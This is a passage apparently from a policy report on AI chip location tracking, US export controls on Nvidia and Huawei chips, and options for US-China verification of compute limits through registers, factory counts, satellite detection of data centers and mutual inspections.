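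Washington went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. But Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that the H200 had "yet to generate any revenue" in China and that Nvidia didn't know whether Beijing would allow imports. Licensed sales were still very small in August, and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

### Why tracking might drive buyers away

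The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It argues that tracking features could make American chips look like tools of US regulation instead of neutral equipment. Customers worried about American oversight would then look for other suppliers, even if those suppliers' chips were worse.

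Cost is a small part of chipmakers' objection to tracking rules. CSIS estimates that the firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million, and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-center business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. CSIS also counts the costs of audits, legal work and incident response, but thinks chipmakers worry mainly about losing sales in countries that want control of their own technology.

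CSIS offers two precedents. In the first, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concern about US control through its software. The second is the Clipper chip, an encryption device introduced by the US government in 1993 that gave American agencies access to the messages it protected. The government hoped companies would adopt it voluntarily, but few did. In 1994 a researcher showed how users could keep encrypting messages without giving the government access, and by 1996 the project had ended.

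Both examples show that customers care about foreign control, but neither closely matches chip tracking. Rising costs also put countries off the F-35. The Clipper chip let officials read private messages, while a timed ping gives only a rough location. Customers in the 1990s could also easily buy encryption without a backdoor. A customer who wants to avoid Nvidia today has fewer choices, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. CSIS suggests that suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel could benefit, but none sells AI accelerators on a scale close to Nvidia's.

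Tracking could also create security weaknesses. Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that features that "call home" would give attackers a new target, and that a database of chip locations could reveal sensitive sites. A military or intelligence customer might therefore avoid tracked chips even if it trusted the US government.

Trade groups have made the commercial argument more bluntly. The Information Technology Industry Council, for example, warned that tracking requirements could make US chip companies "less competitive". These groups represent companies that would have to comply, so their warnings are a reason to look for lost sales but not evidence of them.

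### What supporters of tracking answer

Supporters reply that a location check cannot stop a chip from working. The ping method that CSET favors measures how long a reply takes, which doesn't require a way to switch the chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics, adds that software could check location without any change to the chip. The software would have no access to the customer's models or data, and companies would keep the location records unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

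The bill also has a clause, quoted by the Action Fund, saying that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work). This prevents the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. The Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

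A cautious buyer had some reason to worry that stricter requirements might follow location checks. According to CSIS, the 2025 Senate bill would have required location checks first, then had the Commerce and Defense Departments study further mechanisms, including ones that reduce a chip's performance. The government could have required those mechanisms within two years if it judged them appropriate. The House committee has since revised its version of the bill, but foreign customers had already seen the original.

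Dropping the tracking requirement wouldn't remove buyers' fear that a foreign supplier could disable their chips. Any company that writes a chip's firmware could in principle disable the chip through an update, and an owner who refuses updates goes without security fixes. This applies to both Huawei and Nvidia, so a customer who switched from one to the other would still have to trust a foreign supplier.

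The Action Fund's best argument is that if US officials can't tell which chips smugglers have diverted, they may block exports to whole countries where smuggling is common. Customers who cannot buy American chips at all have a much stronger reason to try Chinese ones than customers who have to install location software. In principle, reliable tracking would let the US approve more sales.

As of late 2026, tracking has come on top of export restrictions instead of replacing them. Nvidia released its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a free service in May, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The Commerce Department still added its license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries in November. Supporters can fairly answer that officials have had little time to learn whether the tool works.

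Nvidia's conduct has weakened its objection to tracking, though not its objection to kill switches. The company had argued that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, but it is now making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the US, so those customers can no longer decide whether to be tracked. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results are for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia evidently either expects to keep most of these customers' business or prefers losing some of it to the restrictions Congress might otherwise impose.

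### What moved the Chinese market

China wanted its own chips long before anyone proposed tracking Nvidia's. It barred foreign security modules from its computers in 2007, and its chipmakers have been working toward self-sufficiency since the US began cutting off Huawei in 2019. CSIS itself says Beijing used earlier export controls, not tracking, to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads.

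The timing of Nvidia's losses supports the same conclusion. Huang estimated that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. IDC's shipment figures imply a share of roughly 63% in the first half of 2025, which ended a month before the summons. A year later, the share had fallen to 34%. Huang and IDC may not have measured the same thing, but about half of the decline seems to have come before the H20 dispute, so tracking could have contributed only to the rest.

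Even the later losses have several other explanations. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two senior US officials, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, publicly said that the chip was far from Nvidia's best and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Those remarks would have given Chinese officials good reason to discourage H20 purchases even if the chip had no security problem.

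The H200 comes closer to a test because it removed the complaint that Washington was selling China only weak chips. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California think tank, concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales policy did not appear to be changing China's push for its own AI stack. IST also noted that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or let companies import American chips only if they buy Chinese ones too. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that China was unlikely to change course whether or not Nvidia could sell there.

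These findings show that better access to American chips was not enough to change Beijing's plans. The effect of tracking remains unclear, because the US never offered the H200 without the prospect of tracking. Nvidia announced its location software within days of the H200 approval, and the Chip Security Act was still before Congress.

Chinese companies instead attributed their most recent decisions to new US limits on renting Nvidia computing in overseas data centers. Reuters reported on December 2 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers (carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its budget (Faisal, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, 2026). All three were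 waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the limits before settling on an amount.

Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip, so the companies that rent chips could have accepted tracking. They are changing their plans because they may lose access altogether.

Parameter, a financial news site, reported that Chinese officials had blocked technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. If so, security concerns would have directly affected sales, but it would still be unclear whether officials feared tracking in particular or used security as a convenient reason to support Huawei.

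Tracking could also increase demand for Chinese chips by stopping smuggling. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips over two years works out to about a fifth as many every six months as Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If perfect tracking ended the smuggling and every customer turned to Huawei, demand for Huawei's chips would rise by about that much. Huawei could not meet the extra demand for now, so the immediate results would probably be higher prices and less computing power for the smugglers' customers. The US would count that as a success, but the extra demand would also give Chinese chipmakers more reason to expand.

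Restrictions and tracking proposals have repeatedly arrived together, which makes their effects very hard to separate:

| When | Tracking | Access to US chips |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2025 | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act | The US blocks H20 sales |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan proposes location checks, and China summons Nvidia | The US lifts the block |
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces location software | The US approves H200 sales |
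| November 2026 | Nvidia requires its tracking tool for neoclouds outside the US | The US adds license requirements for five countries and tightens limits on remote access |

Throughout this period, China was also supporting its own chipmakers, and Huawei was producing more chips. With so many changes at once, nobody can calculate how many sales Nvidia lost because of tracking. But the evidence suggests that tracking mattered less than export restrictions and China's own industrial policy, which can explain most of the shift. The tracking proposals gave Beijing a public argument for a policy it already had, and that argument may have persuaded some hesitant buyers to give up Nvidia.

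### Buyers outside the US and China

Third countries should be a better test, because many of their governments have no domestic chipmaker to protect, but so far they have bought too few Chinese accelerators to show a pattern. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand chips, and not its best model, because it could not make enough of that model.

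Huawei bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 for training models and 600 for running finished ones. Stan estimates that together they would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. The US State Department still began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Cairo.

Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that soon after Xi's visit in September, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data center with Nvidia technology. Egypt did not publish its reasons, and the announcement doesn't settle the outcome of Huawei's bid. But the prospect of American tracking did not stop Egypt from choosing Nvidia for its first large AI data center.

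Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). No government outside China had publicly picked Chinese AI chips over American ones before then, and Malaysia had not signed anything when the story appeared.

*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that Malaysia wants the project to keep national data under domestic control. This aim may be the closest to the fear that CSIS describes, because a government that holds it could also dislike a foreign tracking system. But location software does not read data, and Huawei is a foreign supplier too. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with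 the government's discussions who said it saw the choice as purely commercial, and neither explanation involves tracking.

If Malaysia does choose Huawei, the decision will now be even harder to interpret, since a government might buy Ascend chips simply because it could not get Nvidia's. In late November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Tanner notes in *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

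Washington is also pressing countries not to buy from Huawei. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export rules, even when the buyer and seller were both outside the US. By September 2026, no government had openly defied the warning. A country that dislikes American tracking therefore has to weigh it against the risk of American penalties, which could do it much more harm. Some buyers may want untracked chips but avoid them because of this pressure, so the lack of Huawei sales is weak evidence that buyers don't mind tracking.

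Huawei is trying to reach foreign customers without selling them hardware. It opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service is designed to sustain a training job for 40 days. Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that the company is also considering using Ascend chips in Latin America.

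A rented chip is a poor choice for anyone worried about remote control. Huawei would know where the chip was and who was using it, and it could end the service at any time. If many foreign customers rent from Huawei anyway, they probably care more about price and availability than about a kill switch.

### Tracking both makers' chips in one data center

Nvidia and Huawei chips with separate tracking systems could run in the same data center. Each chip would respond to its own maker's servers using its own key, so neither company would need the other's cooperation. Phones already meet rival requirements this way by supporting both WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, and ordinary Wi-Fi encryption. The data center's owner could put the two groups of chips on separate networks so that Nvidia's software could not monitor the Huawei machines.

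So far, mainly US policymakers have pushed for tracking exported chips. China could also require tracking for exports of Huawei's Ascend chips, perhaps to protect its technology or to keep scarce chips from unapproved buyers. That would remove much of Huawei's appeal to customers who want to avoid tracking. It would cause few technical problems for a data center that already tracks its Nvidia chips.

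Legal conflicts could be more serious than technical ones, especially inside China. The US might approve an H200 for a Chinese data center on condition that the chip reports its location, while China's regulator demanded proof that the chip could not do so. No design could meet both requirements. Publishing the location software would let Chinese experts check that it did nothing but report location, but this would not help if Beijing objected to any reporting.

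In a third country, American auditors checking a data center's Nvidia chips could also see Huawei's Ascend chips in the same building. Washington has warned that using some Ascend chips may break its rules, so the audit could expose the owner to penalties. An owner with both kinds would have good reason to keep them at separate sites, or to buy from only one side. A mixed data center would be a safe investment only if Washington assured the owner in writing that the Ascend chips were allowed, and Beijing accepted American auditors near Huawei's equipment.

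## International monitoring with two sources of chips

A US-China agreement to limit AI training would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and secret data centers as well as declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitoring of such an agreement into three tasks:

- keeping chips that inspectors already monitor within the rules
- bringing every new chip under monitoring as it leaves the factory
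- finding hidden chips that nobody declared

Good control of the factories makes the search for hidden chips much easier. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, inspectors need to search only once, when the agreement begins. They would have to keep searching if factories could sell chips in secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask only whether each task is technically possible. They don't address how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, which is where a second source of chips causes the most trouble.

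### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

For chips already under monitoring, a second source mostly adds work for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten propose combining on-site inspectors with on-chip and off-chip checks, and having the operator cut the power if doubts remain. Inspectors would need separate firmware records, meter tests and power recordings for each maker's chips. IDC counted 11 Chinese suppliers.

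Shutdown is a reliable last resort only for a government that can order it. American inspectors in Inner Mongolia could report a violation, but only the Chinese authorities could cut the power. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which could let a foreign government shut down the chips. But China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a suspected kill switch, so it is unlikely to accept a real one. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations early enough for the other government to respond, for example by suspending its own limits.

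### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can be controlled because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. In their proposal, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines outside the system, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

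China is building a substitute for each part of this supply chain. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older lithography machines, and Huawei has developed high-bandwidth memory with CXMT, so a list of three memory makers is already incomplete.

The Chinese supply chain also seems to run through only a few companies, so inspectors would not have many more factories to visit. The bigger change is who can stop production. When TSMC made nearly every advanced chip, the US and its allies could in principle have halted the supply without China's agreement. They cannot halt production at SMIC, so control over new chips now depends on Beijing's consent.

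#### Checking a factory's declared output

Inspectors could check a chip factory the way nuclear inspectors check a fuel plant, by comparing what goes in with what comes out. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on each silicon wafer. About 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950 fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, and each finished accelerator needs two. A factory that wanted to hide chips would understate its yield, the share of dies that work.

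Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers and declares a yield of 30%, which would give 210,000 accelerators. If the true yield is 50%, it has made 350,000 and can hide 140,000. The low declared yield would be believable, because SMIC does get fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC.

Counting high-bandwidth memory would make hiding chips much harder. If each accelerator used four stacks, the declared chips would need 840,000 stacks and the hidden ones another 560,000. The cheater would have to falsify the memory maker's records too, along with the logs of the machines that test each die.

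These comparisons rely on counts at the doors and between stages, so inspectors would not have to see the manufacturing process. American inspectors worked in a similar way at the gates of the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. But thousands of loose dies could fit in a suitcase, which is easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile, so inspectors would also need the test logs and memory records.

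China would expect the same access to Nvidia's suppliers, and many of those are outside the US. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and two of the three established memory makers are South Korean. Taiwan and South Korea would have to open factories to inspectors under a deal between two other governments. Taiwan's status may not prevent inspections, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites there for decades under arrangements that involve the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member.

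A completely secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and expect this to remain true for the next few years. ASML should know where it delivered its chipmaking machines, so inspectors could compare its list with the factories each country declares to help confirm that none are hidden. As Chinese companies make more of their own equipment, more of the delivery records will be in China.

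#### Registers of chips

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are, but only three include inspections of chip factories. A register will miss chips if the factory counts it relies on are incomplete. If TSMC were the dominant manufacturer, the treaty's organizers could compare the register with its records, but with a second supply chain they would also need reliable counts from SMIC.

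Either government could begin keeping such records without a treaty. It could require its chipmakers to log every accelerator's identity, buyer and destination. The government could keep the log secret but give the other side a cryptographic hash of each month's entries. If the two governments later agreed to share their logs, the hashes would show whether anyone had changed the entries. The hashes wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start, so inspectors would also have to compare the logs with factory and memory-chip records.

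### How many chips there are

Epoch AI has the best public estimate of the world's stock of frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to put the total at 20.2 million. They attribute 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to owners in China whom the data does not name individually, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centers that hold about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so governments with intelligence agencies could presumably find many more.

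The figure for China looks far too low beside IDC's count of 2.008 million accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026 alone. The two counts measure different things:

| | Epoch AI's data | IDC's count |
|---|---|---|
| Chips included | Frontier AI chips | All accelerators, including weaker ones |
| Period | Running total of production | Six months of shipments |
| What makes a chip "Chinese" | Its owner | Delivery to the Chinese market |

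A count by owner would include a Chinese company's GPUs in Malaysia, but a count of shipments to China would not. The July 2026 paper also probably used data that missed most or all of the six months IDC covered. Epoch AI often converts chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, which would shrink any figure for Chinese chips. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and a treaty would need much better numbers. The two governments would first have to agree on which models count as AI chips and whether to count a chip under its owner's country, its maker's country or the country where it is located.

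Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for after investigators trace everything they can. That gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million H100s would be enough to exceed even the loosest training limit in the eight proposals.

### Finding hidden data centers

Satellites can find a large data center without the host government's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that.

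| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10 MW limit rests on a single study, in which software that classified satellite images recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four data centers are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Electricity records could help, but inspectors need the local utility's cooperation to see them. Millions of ordinary businesses also each use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data center.

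These limits also apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government disguised the cooling equipment or placed the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. Some proposals would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while others set the limit as high as 10<sup>27</sup>. At 30% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 39 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellite monitoring could therefore work fairly well for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> if nobody disguised the sites, but not for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, which 1,000 H100s could pass in 39 days.

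A second supply chain makes the search harder because American investigators have no sales records for Ascend chips and must look for buildings. But Ascend clusters may be easier to spot from above, because satellite images show cooling equipment rather than chips. If an Ascend cluster needed twice as much electricity, and therefore cooling, for the same work, it would become visible at about 5,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

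Six of the eight proposals allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. These could settle doubts about a few dozen buildings but could not cover every small data center, since an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide use more than 0.1 MW.

### What a gap in coverage could hide

Suppose that inspectors trusted the governance features on Nvidia and other US-designed chips, while Chinese chips had none. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI's data attributes to China can serve as a rough stand-in for the Chinese chips. Each counts here as half an H100, which is Epoch AI's weight for an Ascend 950, and every other chip counts as one H100.

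The unmonitored chips would be 5.5% of the world's total by number and about 3% by computing power. The number of training runs they could complete in a year is:

runs = chips × peak rate × utilization × 31.5 million seconds ÷ threshold

The unmonitored chips could perform about 5.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, assuming each has a peak rate of 0.49 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 30% utilization.

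| Threshold | Where it appears | Runs a year using all unmonitored chips | Runs a year using a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Strictest proposed ban | 5,200 | 520 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act and one proposed ban | 520 | 52 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Former US reporting rule | 52 | 5 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Two proposed bans | 5 | One every two years |

A system that covered 97% of the world's computing power could still miss five runs a year at the most permissive limit. The absolute amount of computing power that escapes monitoring is a better measure of safety than the percentage covered, because one forbidden run may be enough to defeat the agreement.

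The example is crude, because some of the 1.12 million chips are surely Nvidia's, which would make the gap smaller, and the figure may already be in H100-equivalents, which would double the number of runs. The gap is also growing quickly. At the rate IDC counted in early 2026, Huawei alone ships about 1.14 million accelerators a year in China, roughly as many as the unmonitored stock in the example.

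If Beijing did not trust keys that an American company had certified, it would see the coverage the other way around and regard the 97% as unmonitored. Features on only one side's chips therefore can't support a treaty, even if they work well.

### Three ways to organize inspections

#### One agency and one hardware standard

Under the most ambitious design, a single international agency would keep the register, set the counting rules and require the same governance feature in every AI chip. The strongest argument for this design is that nobody could exploit the weaker of two systems. Developers could not move work to chips that counted operations more leniently, and owners who wanted to cheat could not choose the less careful certifier. Countries such as Malaysia, which may end up with both kinds of chip, would have one set of rules.

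People close to governments and international bodies support international monitoring of AI chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling the movement of AI hardware or by changing its design. Ansari describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

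The nuclear precedent supports the agency more than it supports the hardware standard. The IAEA inspects reactors of many designs from several countries and has never required a common design. It relies on records, seals, cameras and visits. The United States and China have little experience of being inspected. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, they open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, while most other countries must accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

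The two governments also disagree about who should be in charge. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the Sandia National Laboratories website, points to conflicting policy statements on the role of the United Nations and similar bodies.

#### Two national systems that check each other

Under mutual recognition, each country would certify and monitor its own chips, and the other would accept the results under agreed conditions. Neither would have to adopt the other's hardware, keys or algorithms. Two nuclear arrangements show how this can work.

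Euratom, the European nuclear community, had its own inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and its members wanted to keep them. A 1973 agreement lets the IAEA use Euratom's findings but requires it to reach its own conclusions, partly through its own measurements. In 1992 the two agreed to share equipment and divide some of the work to reduce duplication.

Argentina and Brazil are a closer match because they were rivals with separate technology. Both had developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment sites in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA joined through a four-party agreement later that year and also does its own checks.

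ABACC is the best argument for this design because it shows that rivals can inspect each other without merging their technology. The arrangement also accommodated trade secrets. When Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors in 2004, the two sides agreed on a method that let inspectors track the uranium without fully seeing the machines. Inspectors at an SMIC factory could similarly count wafers and dies without seeing how the company makes them.

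But Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier, and neither had nuclear weapons. The US and China are still competing in AI. They would also have no equivalent of the IAEA to support them unless they created one.

Neither precedent involves accepting the other side's certificate without checking. A US-China version would therefore need inspectors to sample chips, visit sites and challenge records, in addition to an agreement to honor Huawei's and Nvidia's endorsements. The same checks would be needed to make attestation believable.

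#### Off-chip inspection only

The remaining design relies on inspectors, cameras, power sensors, network devices and reruns of computations instead of governance features inside chips. It can start with chips already in use, and neither government has to redesign a chip or trust its maker. It would also still work if a third major chip supplier emerged.

*Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a system in which simple devices in each data center would record evidence about the work done there, and a separate data center that both sides had verified would analyze the evidence without revealing secrets. The two governments would then mostly need to trust the separate data center, which they could build and guard together.

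This monitoring would require physical access, which governments have refused before. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the nuclear test ban negotiations that ended in 1963 failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification. An AI treaty could similarly cover only training runs so large that satellites can see the data centers used for them.

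| Design | What each government must accept | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| One agency, one hardware standard | A jointly approved feature in every AI chip | Probably the 2030s |
| Two systems that check each other | Rival inspectors at factories and data centers | Registers and visits early, on-chip evidence later |
| Off-chip inspection only | Rival inspectors and sensors in data centers | Visits and cameras at once, sensors after further tests |

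The most practical choice is probably an agency like ABACC that uses off-chip methods first. It could give more weight to on-chip reports later, if both sides came to trust them. Export enforcement may provide some of the groundwork. IAPS describes checks on chips' locations, users and uses that would take about a year to put in place. It lists accredited outside auditors as one option for carrying them out, and expects that the checks could also help monitor future agreements. Auditors who answer to the US government would need Chinese counterparts, but both could follow the same procedures.

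### Whether the technology will arrive in time

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits built into hardware. The methods that already work, such as cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring, suit domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate.

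Even if work began now, on-chip metering would not be widespread before 2032. Ansari warns that chip production may stay concentrated enough for governments to require such features only until about then. Metering could therefore be ready just when governments can no longer get it into every chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried, and expect production to stay concentrated for years. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Very few factories can make frontier chips, and that will probably remain true into the 2030s. But one group of allied governments no longer controls all of those factories, and if Washington wants a feature in every chip, it is already too late to get it into the ones made in China.

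Ansari's deadline applies mainly to features that one side imposes. If both governments signed a treaty, trusted features could still be added after the deadline, because Beijing can order SMIC and Huawei to include them. For a joint system, the more urgent problem is the number of older chips. If an Ascend or Nvidia accelerator enters service without trusted features, inspectors will have to monitor it from outside for the rest of its working life.

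### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes it as a failure and says China sent Foreign Ministry officials instead of technical experts. AI came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced new AI talks as a formal result of the summit, while the US at first issued no matching statement.

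The talks became more definite in September, when President Xi visited the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. They did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal. According to China's account, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

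Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, but the two countries' leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

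The clearest commitment from Shenzhen, which Bessent describes in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would be extremely hard to verify because a power sensor or chip register can't show whether an officer approved a strike. *Verification for International AI Governance* also predicts political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. None of the reported commitments would let either country inspect the other's chips, factories or data centers.

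Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s as it built its own chip stack, and that it was "probably many years behind". A US government that believes this has less reason to negotiate over Chinese chips now. But in the coverage example, which already counts a Chinese chip as half an H100, the unmonitored chips could still complete dozens of large training runs a year.

Vice President JD Vance had earlier explained why verification matters to the US position. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in Cankaya and colleagues). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, uses a similar point to argue for a pact. Wagman argues that each country can accept restraint only if it is confident that the other is also restrained, so the agreement needs shared warning signs and enforceable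 limits instead of trust.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) instead recommends starting with "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan presents as modest and pragmatic. Each country would mainly work on safety at home, so neither would have to inspect the other. That makes this approach much easier to start, but it would not answer Vance's question about a pause.

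The AI industry is also pressing for verification tools. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They want research that both sides can trust, and say that practical arrangements will need more testing with public authorities and companies.

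One Cold War model for that research is the Joint Verification Experiment, cited by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on checking nuclear tests. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later the governments brought a long-delayed treaty limiting the size of tests into force. American and Chinese engineers could jointly test one power sensor design on an H100 in the US and an Ascend chip in China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but their unfinished business is mostly about tariffs.
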